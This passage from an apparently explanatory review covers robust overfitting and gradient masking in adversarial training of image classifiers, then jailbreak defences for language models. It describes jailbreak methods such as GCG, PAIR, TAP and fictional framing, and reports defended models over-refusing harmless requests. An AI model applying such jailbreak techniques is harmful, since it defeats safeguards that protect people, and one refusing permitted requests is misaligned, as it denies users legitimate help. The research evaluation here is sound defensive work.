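They also prove a theorem about how this could happen in a simplified two-layer network. Each training image consists of one informative patch and several patches of random noise. In most images, the informative patch contains a feature that the network can represent, but in a few it contains one that the network can't. Training proceeds in two stages:

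- The network learns the usable feature, its loss on most images shrinks, and their gradients fade.
- The remaining gradients come from the few other images, which the network can fit only through their noise patches.

An attacker can then add the memorised noise pattern to a new image and overpower the useful feature. In this model, robust test error tends to zero when there are no unlearnable images, but is at least about one half when there are even a few. The model is idealised because it assumes that the network cannot detect one feature and requires the number of input dimensions to be at least about the square of the number of images, which would be 2.5 billion for CIFAR-10.

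### Softer labels

If confident labels on hard images do the damage, less confident ones should help. Dong and colleagues use *temporal ensembling*, which keeps a running average p of the network's predictions for each clean training image and updates it after every epoch:

$$p \;\leftarrow\; 0.9\,p + 0.1\,f(x)$$

The training loss then includes a penalty of 30 times the squared distance between the prediction on the attacked image and p, the average of the network's earlier predictions for that image. Suppose there are two classes, the first is correct, and p is (0.6, 0.4). Changing the attacked prediction from (0.6, 0.4) to (1, 0) lowers the ordinary loss by 0.51 but adds a penalty of 30 × (0.16 + 0.16) = 9.6. The total loss therefore rises if the network becomes certain about an image on which its earlier predictions were uncertain.

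They compared this with label smoothing and other remedies on the same ResNet-18. Self-adaptive training replaces the labels with averaged predictions. Another method combines *distillation*, in which a network learns from another network's predictions, with averaging of the weights. In co-teaching, two networks each choose the training images that the other uses. The figures are accuracy on test images:

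| Training | PGD-10, best | PGD-10, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.64% | 44.92% | 47.74% | 41.84% |
| With label smoothing | 53.70% | 48.90% | 49.02% | 44.39% |
| With co-teaching | 51.27% | 50.52% | 49.60% | 48.49% |
| With self-adaptive training | 53.81% | 53.31% | 50.21% | 49.73% |
| With distillation and weight averaging | 54.89% | 53.80% | 50.42% | 49.83% |
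| With temporal ensembling | 55.79% | 54.83% | 50.59% | 49.62% |

Temporal ensembling does best under PGD-10, with 55.79% at the best checkpoint and 54.83% at the end. Under AutoAttack, two of the other methods finish slightly ahead of it. Most of its benefit also comes from avoiding the decline. Its final accuracy under AutoAttack is 7.8 points above that of plain PGD training, but only 1.9 points above what plain training had at its peak. (The peaks are slightly flattering, because Dong and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its accuracy on the test set.)

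Lee and colleagues smooth each label in proportion to the difficulty of the image. On CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of a PGD-trained network under A³ from 51.80% to 54.03%, whereas spreading the same total smoothing evenly over all images gave 51.99%. This supports their view that the hard images are the ones that matter. On the SVHN house numbers, however, accuracy under PGD rose by 24 points, from 52.88% to 76.53%, while accuracy under A³ rose by only 7, from 35.20% to 42.01%. Most of the gain under PGD was therefore not real robustness.

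Distillation also shows the effect of confidence, because the learner (the "student") copies the probabilities of an already robust "teacher". *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* compares two teachers across five distillation methods. One had 66.10% accuracy under AutoAttack but was almost certain about the unlearnable images, with an average entropy of 0.059. (Entropy measures uncertainty, and with ten classes it can be at most 2.30.) The other had 57.71% accuracy and an entropy of 1.882. Students of the confident teacher lost 7.23 points of robust accuracy between their peak and the end of training, and finished at 40.68% under AutoAttack on average. Students of the uncertain teacher lost 0.53 points and finished at 50.59%. The two teachers differ in more than their confidence, but entropy on hard images also predicted students' robustness well across a wider set of teachers.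 In that set, the teachers' own robustness was negatively correlated with their students' robustness.

### Which false labels does robust training fit?

In the main experiment by Sanyal and colleagues, robust training fitted fewer false labels than ordinary training did, but it still fitted most of them. This largely agrees with the nearly perfect fit to shuffled labels, even though they report that robust training ignores label noise. The experiment gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, or about 9,000 images, and about 8,100 of those labels must have been wrong. An ordinary network fitted all the labels. An adversarially trained one, with a budget of 0.3, misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels, so it had still fitted roughly seven out of every eight false labels.

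How much of the training set remains unfitted depends on the perturbation budget, the network and the length of training. When Sanyal and colleagues raised the limit on the Euclidean length of the change from 0 to 1, a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean training images fell from 99.98% to 86.03%. A ResNet-18 misclassifies the unlearnable images at its peak but fits them by the end of training, even when the labels are shuffled. Stopping training early can therefore leave many false labels unfitted even though the network has the capacity to fit them.

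PGD training can fit a training set with a tenth of its labels shuffled, but it fails when every label is random. The true labels probably help in the same way as introducing the attack gradually, which let Dong and colleagues fit random labels. The network first learns general features from the correctly labelled images. As the loss on these images shrinks, the shuffled images provide more of the gradient, and by then the network is well past the early stage at which unstable gradients can stop it from learning.

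The two-stage theorem describes the same order of events. Lee and colleagues also trained networks on only the 10,000 hardest images, with their true labels. Ordinary training reached 77.60% accuracy on clean test images, while PGD training reached 19.92% on clean test images and 8.68% under attack. This gap would be expected if PGD training needs some easy images to get started, but test accuracy doesn't measure how well the network fitted the hard ones. Measuring the gradients from the shuffled images before and after the peak would test the explanation more directly.

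## How can memorised robustness be told from real robustness?

Adversarial training can fit thousands of shuffled labels almost perfectly, so high accuracy on attacked training images doesn't show how a network will handle attacked images it has never seen. A better test uses new images, and a stronger one also uses attacks the network did not train against. The table lists the evidence from weakest to strongest.

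| Evidence | What a high score rules out | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on attacked training images | A network that cannot fit the attacked images at all | Stored examples, a learned attack pattern, gradient masking |
| Accuracy on test images under the training attack | A network that has only stored its training examples | A learned attack pattern, such as label leaking, and gradient masking |
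| Accuracy on test images under attacks unseen in training | Resistance to the training attack alone | Gradient masking that defeats every attack tried |
| Accuracy on test images under attacks designed for the model | Masking that the attack's designer knew how to get around | Harmful changes that nobody has yet found a way to reach |
| Certified accuracy on test images | Any harmful change within the budget, for each input with a proof | Larger changes, other kinds of change, images from another source |

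The wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM passed the checks only up to the second row. It scored 95.1% on FGSM versions of test images but 0.0% under PGD.

A certificate, which is a proof that no allowed change to an image alters the network's answer, is strong evidence only if it covers test images. A network can in principle memorise random labels robustly, and every training image could then have a valid certificate, but the network would still be right on only about 10% of new images.

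### Random labels as a control

The random-label test can serve as a control for any claim based on training accuracy. A researcher can train a second network with the same architecture, attack and settings, but with shuffled labels, then run the same strong attack on both networks' training images and compare the scores.

Let R mean that a network is robust on new images, and let S be its robust training accuracy. By Bayes' rule,

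$$\frac{P(R \mid S)}{P(\text{not } R \mid S)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not } R)} \times \frac{P(S \mid R)}{P(S \mid \text{not } R)}$$

A network can't learn anything from random labels that would make it robust on new images, so the control estimates P(S | not R), the probability that a network scores this well on attacked training images without being robust on new ones. If the recipe fits shuffled labels as well as true ones, the likelihood ratio P(S | R) / P(S | not R) is about 1, and robust training accuracy alone is no evidence of robustness on new data. Dong and colleagues found this with unregularised TRADES networks, which scored almost 100% on attacked training images with either kind of label.

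The control doesn't show that the network trained on true labels has memorised them. That network scored 37.47% on attacked test images, so it had clearly learned something general.

Failure to fit random labels is also hard to interpret, because it may only mean that the optimisation was difficult. PGD training failed on random labels from scratch but succeeded when Dong and colleagues introduced the attack gradually. A fairer control for PGD training would be to shuffle perhaps a tenth of the labels and compare how well the network fits those images with how well it fits the same images under their true labels.

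With crops, flips and weight decay, TRADES reached 97.28% with true labels and 69.62% with random ones. A high score from that recipe is therefore some evidence that the network used a real relation between images and labels, but it doesn't show how well that relation holds on new images. The random-label control also can't detect gradient masking, which may affect both networks, because it changes the labels and not the attack.

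Random labels on test images could also help to detect label leaking. An evaluator would give each image a random label, compute the attack from that label, and count how often the network's answer matches it. With ten classes, the expected match rate is 10% if the attack carries no trace of the label, and lower if the attack works, because it pushes the network away from that label. A rate clearly above 10% would therefore show a leak, but a lower rate would not rule one out, since the image's own features may outweigh the trace.

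### Checks on the attack

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound, so a high figure may just mean that the attack failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five warning signs of this:

- One-step attacks do better than multi-step ones.
- Black-box attacks, which don't use the network's gradients, do better than white-box ones.
- Some accuracy survives an unlimited budget.
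- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

The one-pixel network B, whose margin after a change of δ was 5 − 24δ + 24δ², shows two of these signs. FGSM with a budget of 1 doesn't fool it, but a random change within that budget fools it about one time in five, so there is about a 90% chance that at least one of ten random tries will succeed. FGSM does fool it with a budget of 0.5, so halving the budget makes the attack stronger.

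**Steps and restarts.** An attack that keeps the most harmful point it has found can't get weaker with more steps, and a new random start may lead it to a more harmful point. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tested a ResNet-18 with 1 to 200 steps of PGD, and accuracy fell with more steps, as expected. Very short attacks can badly overstate robustness, as PGD-3 did during catastrophic overfitting. But a curve that has levelled off doesn't prove that the attack has found the maximum loss. When Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes, the loss levelled off below the value their self-adjusting version reached.

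**A different loss.** More steps are no help if the gradient is zero. Write zᵢ for the network's score for class i and pᵢ for the probability it gives that class. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

Suppose the scores are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. Then 1 − p_y is about 0.13, and the attack has a usable gradient. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes none of the network's decisions, but the wrong classes' probabilities fall to about 10⁻⁸⁷ or less, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Croce and Hein therefore use a ratio that doesn't depend on scale:

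$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. The ratio is −0.5 before and after the multiplication. On 43 published models, switching from cross-entropy to this loss lowered average accuracy under their version of PGD from 54.00% to 48.53%. The best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy had averaged 54.84%, so the choice of loss mattered more than the choice of step size. The loss probably matters most on training images, where a network that has memorised its labels tends to be extremely confident.

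Square Attack uses only the network's outputs, so misleading gradients don't affect it. Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 networks show why one attack is rarely enough. The first network is from Mądry and colleagues, and the other three are from separate 2020 defence papers by Pang and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues, and Chan and colleagues. The perturbation limit is about 8/255 for all four.

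| Network | Clean | PGD variant, cross-entropy | PGD variant, ratio loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four attacks | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Chan | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |

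On the Mądry network, accuracy under the three gradient attacks differs by at most half a point and Square Attack is weaker, as expected for a network without masking. On Xiao's network, Square Attack lowers accuracy about 12 points further than the best gradient attack, and FAB finds no adversarial examples. On Chan's network, Square Attack is the weakest of the four, succeeding on only about a quarter of the images that the network misclassifies under at least one of the four attacks.

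**Transferred examples.** A white-box attacker can always use adversarial examples computed on another network, so a white-box attack that does worse than those examples isn't working properly. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct each image before classifying it. One, Hyperprior, resisted attacks that used its own gradients but failed against black-box attacks and substitute gradients. The high-realism version of another, CRDR, lost little accuracy, and PGD with the true gradients was the best or nearly the best attack on it. But substitute gradients sometimes did better at a budget of 16/255, which suggests some gradient masking there.

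*RobustBlack* (2024) compared gradients on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that robust networks resemble one another more than they resemble undefended networks, even across very different architectures. Adversarial examples transferred from an undefended network are therefore a poor test of a robust one. Resisting transferred examples is weak evidence of robustness whatever their source, since even those made on a robust network succeeded at most 12.5% of the time against the strongest defence.

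**A very large budget.** With a budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network must then give them all the same answer, so its worst-case accuracy on ten equally common classes is at most 10%. At 255/255 the attacker can substitute any image, and worst-case accuracy is zero unless the network gives every image the same answer. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a multi-step attack with that budget left a ResNet-20 with 16% accuracy because the attack failed to find changes that would have fooled the network.

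One check is whether one-step and multi-step attacks push most pixels the same way, as they do where the loss is nearly linear. If both attacks change every pixel by the full budget, a cosine of c between them means that a share (1 + c)/2 of the pixels move in the same direction. Under that assumption, the drop in cosine from 0.82 to 0.00 that Pan measured during catastrophic overfitting means that agreement fell from 91% to 50%, which is what chance would give. The cosine needs a baseline, because it was only 0.13 on the undefended ImageNet network of Tramèr and colleagues. High agreement isn't conclusive either, since both attacks follow gradients and the same masking could misdirect both.

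*Auto-ART* (2026) automates part of this work by screening for masking before the main attacks. One screen compares white-box with black-box results, using a threshold of 0.15 for the difference.

### How often published claims failed

Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers from the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, their term for gradient masking caused by the design of the defence. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. (One of the seven was a method for detecting adversarial examples and not strictly a defence.) The two whose claims held up were both forms of adversarial training, one of them the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues.

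Many of the broken defences altered the image in a way that has no useful gradient. The main tool against them was *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA). The attacker runs the defended network unchanged but replaces the alteration with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

A defence could round each input to the nearest 0.1 before passing it to the four-input classifier with weights (2, −1, 3, −2). Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and FGSM does nothing. An attacker using BPDA treats the rounding as if it left the input unchanged, and so recovers the gradient of the plain classifier. With a budget of 0.06, the attacker changes the input (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6) to (0.44, 0.46, 0.24, 0.66), which rounds to (0.4, 0.5, 0.2, 0.7). The score falls from 0.3 to −0.5, further than it would have without the rounding.

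*Thermometer encoding* worked on a similar principle, replacing each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it seemed to give 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks with a budget of 0.031. Examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered this to 67%, which was a warning sign. BPDA lowered it to 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had trained against a weak attack, the only kind its builders could run through the encoding, and so had not learned to resist a stronger one.

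Other defences relied on randomness. One rescaled and padded each image at random, and its creators called an attack that accounted for many of these random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging the gradient over random choices, which reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%.

Croce and Hein's re-evaluation two years later applied the same set of attacks, AutoAttack, to every defence. It lowered the claimed accuracy of 48 of 49 models, eight of them by more than 30 points. For the remaining model, the claimed accuracy and AutoAttack's result differed by only 0.03 points, and its creators had tested it with 200 steps of PGD from 180 starts. AutoAttack also lowered all nine results for randomised defences, seven by more than ten points. These counts cover published defences from a particular period, so they don't give a failure rate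 for current work, but they do show that careful researchers often wrongly concluded that a network was robust because their attacks had failed.

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attack designed after the defence is complete plays much the same role as test data. If the researchers then adjust the defence until that attack fails, they have fitted the defence to the attack and need another one to test it.

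### Is AutoAttack still enough?

On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with a budget of 8/255, the best robust accuracy rose from 65.87% in late 2020 to 73.71% in April 2026. No entry on the April list was dated later than 2024, which may reflect fewer submissions as well as slower progress.

The network in second place on the list has the highest AutoAttack score, 75.28%. It uses MeanSparse, an operation that removes small variations in a trained network's internal features. BPDA lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the original network without MeanSparse. A second MeanSparse network fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, compared with 71.07% for its original. Most or all of the apparent gain therefore came from MeanSparse weakening AutoAttack.

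Stronger attacks lowered the AutoAttack figure by more than one point for only four of the 98 defended models. Two were the MeanSparse networks, and one was the network that lost about seven points when attackers used examples from its parent. The fourth was Xiao's, which fell from 18.50% to 7.40% under Square Attack with 30 restarts. All four contain unusual components. The figures for the other models changed little, but some of those models may never have been tested with stronger attacks, because the "best known" figure is the same as the AutoAttack figure when nobody has found a better attack.

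Other evidence also suggests that AutoAttack is accurate for conventional networks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that an attack with a different objective gave the same robustness estimates as AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, although both attacks could still miss the same harmful changes.

AutoAttack remains the standard tool for testing robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) described it that way in September, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. But Croce and Hein proposed it only as a minimal test. RobustBench's maintainers have become more cautious. In 2020 they argued that restricting the kinds of model allowed would make it possible to estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks,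 which are designed for a particular model. A later version qualified this claim with the word "mostly". They now call adaptive and non-adaptive attacks complementary and invite adaptive evaluations, partly because new defences might become overadapted to AutoAttack.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that AutoAttack is of little use for comparing undefended networks because it reduces nearly all of them to below 10% accuracy. The paper uses FGSM and PGD instead, which may be reasonable for ranking ordinary networks but gives up much of the protection against masking. The paper also cites criticism that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution.

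A defence from June 2026 shows why adaptive attacks are still necessary. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) claims 76.4% on CIFAR-10, which would be a record. The defence classifies each image by its distance from the typical features of each class, and it computes those features partly from the network's own predictions for the batch. The paper acknowledges that this obfuscates gradients, and that an earlier version relying only on those predictions was not truly robust. It tests the defence by attacking the ordinary classifier inside it and a smoothed copy of the whole model, and by running Square Attack.

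This is a serious attempt at an adaptive evaluation, but the figure is not directly comparable with the leaderboard. The same protocol gave the underlying network 74.1%, compared with 73.71% on RobustBench, so the protocol was a slightly weaker attack on that network. The claimed gain of 2.3 points is also about as large as the 2.2 points that the top MeanSparse network lost under a BPDA attack. It would be premature to call this progress before other researchers have tried to break it.

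### What a certificate proves

One simple way to certify an input is to calculate, layer by layer, the range of values that each number the network computes can take over all allowed changes to the input. If the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no attack limited to those changes can succeed. Gradient masking can't affect the result, because the calculation doesn't use gradients.

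For the four-input classifier, the score is 0.3 and can fall by at most 8ε, so the answer is certain to be right for every budget below 0.0375. In a deep network, the ranges the method computes become too wide, because it ignores how the numbers depend on one another. Suppose two units both equal z, and z lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Their difference is always zero, but the method only shows that it lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The method can therefore fail to prove that an input is robust even when no attack within the budget could change the network's answer.

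Training a network to keep these ranges narrow makes the proofs much tighter. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network of this kind at a budget of 0.3. Its proven accuracy was 93.32% and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its true worst-case accuracy lies between the two, a gap of 64 of the 10,000 test images. AutoAttack's stronger attacks showed that the 96.38% accuracy under attack reported in the original paper was too high. On CIFAR-10, the certified network on RobustBench has a proven accuracy of only 32.24%. The best uncertified networks score more than twice that under attack, but attacks remain the main evidence that they are robust.

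A certificate also applies only to the kind of change it was proved for. A proof for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel covers every change with a Euclidean length of up to 8/255, or about 0.031. RobustBench's separate Euclidean leaderboard allows a length of 0.5, about 16 times as much, and an attacker could concentrate that change in a few pixels, exceeding the per-pixel limit. Athalye and colleagues note that networks trained only against per-pixel limits have limited robustness to changes measured in other ways. *Auto-ART* tests three measures of size because a good result on one can hide a failure on another.

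## Do language models overfit the attacks they are trained on?

Chatbot developers also train their models against known attacks, but these attacks are text. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a language model to carry out a harmful request it would normally refuse, for example by presenting the request as part of a story. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls adversarial training the basic defence against jailbreaks, but says complete robustness may be impossible. A model trained on known jailbreaks might still fail against most others, much as the networks trained on FGSM failed against PGD.

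### Where the comparison with images breaks down

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) writes the attacker's problem as

$$\hat{x}^* = \arg\max_{\hat{x} \in \mathcal{B}(x,y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid \hat{x})$$

Here x is a harmful request, y is the harmful answer the attacker wants, and 𝓑 is the set of prompts the attacker may try. Training then makes the model more likely to reply safely to x̂*, the worst prompt found. A second loss term keeps the model useful for ordinary requests.

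This has the same structure as the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, but the set 𝓑 contains any text a jailbreak could use, rather than only the versions of an image within the perturbation budget. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) point out in *HarmBench* that the attacker can write a prompt from scratch and doesn't have to preserve the meaning of an original.

Another difference is that an image classifier has to choose between several labels, while a refusal is the right answer to every harmful prompt. A model that refuses everything is therefore immune to jailbreaks but useless, like the small MNIST networks that gave the same answer for every image. A defence's success rate means little without its rate of *over-refusal*, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

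Language models also tend to see each training attack only a few times, whereas the ResNet-18 that showed robust overfitting went through its images 200 times. Language models therefore have fewer chances to memorise the prompts, although a model with billions of weights can store about 3.6 bits per weight, which is ample capacity to do so.

The comparison is closer for *continuous adversarial training*, which perturbs the model's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens) and can use PGD to do so. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) contrasts attacks recomputed during training with the simpler method of collecting attack prompts and fine-tuning on them, which does not adapt to the model's current weights. Regenerated and stored adversarial examples differ in the same way.

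### Training against one automated attack

Mazeika and colleagues trained a language model against greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an automated attack that uses gradients to search for tokens that make a harmful answer more likely. GCG took about 20 minutes to produce one prompt for a model with seven billion weights, so running it from scratch for every batch was impractical. Their method, R2D2, instead kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and improved them throughout training.

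At each of the 500 training steps, the program drew eight prompts from the pool, improved them with five steps of GCG against the current weights, and then updated the model to make the harmful answer less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. Every 50 steps, it restarted a fifth of the prompts to keep the pool varied. On this schedule, the model trained on each prompt about eight times on average before a restart or the end of training, and the prompt changed each time.

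The table compares the result with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built on the same base model but without R2D2. Each figure is the share of 400 harmful requests for which the attack succeeded.

| Attack | Method | Zephyr | With R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Searches for tokens using gradients | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoPrompt | Searches for tokens using gradients | 60.5% | 5.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Uses templates written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% |
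| AutoDAN | Evolves readable templates | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| PAP | Uses persuasion | 32.9% | 24.3% |
| Stochastic few-shot | Samples new prompts from a language model | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| PAIR | Rewrites the prompt after each refusal | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | Searches a tree of rewritten prompts | 66.5% | 60.8% |
| None | Makes the request directly | about 66% | 14.2% |

R2D2 lowered the success rate of every attack, stopping most GCG attacks but hardly affecting TAP. Mazeika and colleagues note that the gains were smallest for attacks unlike GCG, and suggest that training may need to include several different attacks.

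R2D2 also gave good protection against human jailbreaks and AutoDAN, whose readable templates look nothing like GCG's strings, so dissimilarity to GCG isn't the whole explanation. Perhaps a model that has become better at refusing plain requests can still recognise a harmful request inside a template because the template usually leaves its wording unchanged, whereas PAIR and TAP can reword it.

One result also suggests that R2D2 learned to recognise GCG prompts. HarmBench includes 100 requests that come with a passage of background text. R2D2 complied with 48% of these when asked directly. GCG lowered this to 21%, and GCG prompts transferred from other models lowered it to zero. For Zephyr, the three figures were 86%, 90% and 82%.

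An attack that succeeds less often than no attack is the same warning sign as higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones. HarmBench counts an attack as failed whether the model refuses or the strange string only disrupts its answer. But the strings barely disrupted Zephyr, so the R2D2 model had probably learned not to comply with requests that contain them.

### Changing the training attacks

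A cleaner test varies only the attacks used in training. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on AlphaSteer, a defence that corrects a model's internal activations while it runs. They trained it on more and more types of jailbreak and measured how harmful a Mistral model's answers were. They used the StrongREJECT score, which is zero for a refusal and otherwise rises with how specific and convincing the harmful answer is, up to 100 in this paper.

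| Attacks in training | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.34 | 74.67 | 51.34 | 62.86 | 65.49 | 40.59 |
| GCG | 8.78 | 35.78 | 27.13 | 38.47 | 41.26 | 18.80 |
| GCG, AutoDAN | 8.12 | 1.89 | 24.39 | 37.45 | 38.38 | 16.67 |
| GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz | 8.43 | 1.52 | 4.21 | 35.66 | 36.72 | 16.38 |
| All six | 8.22 | 1.84 | 3.40 | 7.77 | 7.20 | 6.75 |

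Training on GCG alone cut the average score on the other five attacks from 59.0 to 32.3, so part of what the defence learned was general and the rest was specific to the attack. Adding AutoDAN to the training set cut the AutoDAN score from 35.78 to 1.89 but lowered the PAIR score by only one point. The PAIR score stayed above 35 until the last row, where PAIR was among the training attacks.

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison by training a model's weights. They first trained an attacking language model to rewrite harmful requests, giving it no examples of jailbreaks and rewarding rewrites that got past the target model while keeping the original intent. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse about 800 of the successful rewrites, along with the plain requests, and repeated the procedure with prompts from PAIR in place of the rewrites.

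Across PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN, PAP and translation into less common languages, the average StrongREJECT score fell by 43.2% after training on the rewrites and by 28.6% after training on PAIR prompts. The model trained on PAIR improved sharply against PAIR but was furthest behind the model trained on the rewrites on AutoDAN, TAP and PAP. Markasserithodi and colleagues conclude that their attacker had found tricks that many jailbreaks share. The experiment shows that the choice of training prompts matters, but the two sets of prompts may also differ in variety and strength, and the experiment involved only one model. *MixAT* (2025) likewise argues for variety, and combines perturbed embeddings with real attack prompts because training on only one generalises less well.

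*AttentionSwitch* (2026) gives evidence against overfitting. Its defence selects a few of a model's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, and adjusts their strength. After training on three kinds of harmful prompt (plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG), the model rejected 96.58% of attacks on average. It rejected 96.44% after training on plain requests alone, 97.18% after training on GCG alone, and 98.32% after training on human-written jailbreaks alone.

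So a defence can resist jailbreaks about as well without having seen any in training. An average may hide one attack that still works, but such a small difference is hard to reconcile with the AlphaSteer results. AlphaSteer is also a simple linear correction, so having few adjustable parts, and therefore less room to fit one attack, may not explain why the results differ. The explanation may lie more in which parts of the model a defence can change than in the defence's size.

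### Perturbing internal representations

Latent adversarial training is meant to avoid relying on known jailbreaks by searching for harmful perturbations of a model's activations instead of harmful prompts. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) proposed it for failures that developers had not anticipated. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) used perturbations chosen to produce a particular harmful behaviour. Untargeted perturbations worked about as well against some attacks but much worse against others, so even this approach depends on the choice of training attack.

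Training on one attack should generalise well to others if different jailbreaks have similar effects inside the model. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, report that they do. In their account, jailbreaks work by removing one direction in the model's activations, the "refusal feature", and training can simulate them by removing it directly. The AlphaSteer results suggest that this account is incomplete, because if all six attacks had the same internal effect, training on GCG should have protected against PAIR much better than it did.

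Chen and colleagues' own defence uses no jailbreak prompts. It starts from the activations of requests the model refuses, searches for directions that would make the model comply, and learns to correct the resulting activations. The table shows each model's average StrongREJECT score on the six attacks and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking OR-Bench questions it refused.

| Defence | Llama 3 8B, harm score | Llama 3 8B, over-refusal | Mistral 7B, harm score | Mistral 7B, over-refusal |
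|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.93 | 7.4% | 59.72 | 1.7% |
| Circuit breakers | 3.85 | 49.0% | 5.42 | 83.3% |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.05 | 38.4% | 6.70 | 32.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 5.38 | 24.4% | 5.86 | 25.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | 4.01 | 16.6% | 5.26 | 20.7% |

Circuit breakers, which disrupt the activations behind harmful answers, have one of the lowest harm scores on Mistral, but the defended model also refuses five in six of the harmless questions. Chen and colleagues' defence causes much less over-refusal, though it still raises the rate on Mistral from 1.7% to 20.7%. Its training data included 500 questions from OR-Bench, so the rate may be higher on unfamiliar questions.

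They also ran GCG against the defended Mistral model. The StrongREJECT score rose from 7.10 to 12.55, and to 15.54 when the attack accounted for the defence's inner workings. The undefended model scored 63.34. This suggests that most of the protection against GCG is real, but testing one type of attack on one model can't show the same for other attacks or models.

### Fixed prompt lists as tests

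Testing a language model on a list of known jailbreaks can mislead, much like testing an image classifier on stored adversarial examples. On JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, none of the PAIR prompts computed earlier on other models succeeded against the CHASE model. When Markasserithodi and colleagues ran PAIR against the model itself, it refused only 11% of the time, and its StrongREJECT score was 0.565 out of 1, compared with 0.705 before training. The two tests used different automated judges, but this could hardly explain such a large gap. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that defences tested on fixed prompt lists often fail against attackers who adapt to the defence.

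### What did the models learn?

A model could refuse its training attacks because it has memorised the prompts, because it has learned surface features of one type of attack, or because it has become more inclined to refuse anything. The aim is for it to recognise harmful requests however they are worded. These possibilities predict different behaviour on new prompts:

| What the model learned | Harmful request, same attack | Harmful request, new attack | Harmless request in the attack's form | Plain harmless request |
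|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training prompts | Complies | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| Surface features of the attack | Refuses | Complies | Refuses | Complies |
| A general tendency to refuse | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Often refuses |
| To recognise harmful requests | Refuses | Refuses | Complies | Complies |

Researchers can check whether a model has merely memorised attack prompts by testing it on new requests with the same attack. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) does this, training on 100 harmful requests in PAIR's format and testing on 100 different ones in the same format. A model could score well on such a test by recognising either surface features of the prompts or actual harm. Memorised prompts are unlikely to explain R2D2's robustness, since it resisted newly computed GCG prompts for requests that HarmBench's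 rules excluded from training.

Surface features explain more, accounting for the R2D2 model's behaviour on GCG strings and probably for much of what the CHASE model learned. The CHASE model refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests but complied with only 44.4% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, which resemble unsafe ones. It answered 96% of the questions about public figures' privacy but only 8% of the harmless questions set in contexts such as games or fiction. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend these refusals on the grounds that most jailbreaks use fictional framings, but acknowledge that the model reacts to the framing instead of the user's intent. The model's score for general conversation also fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

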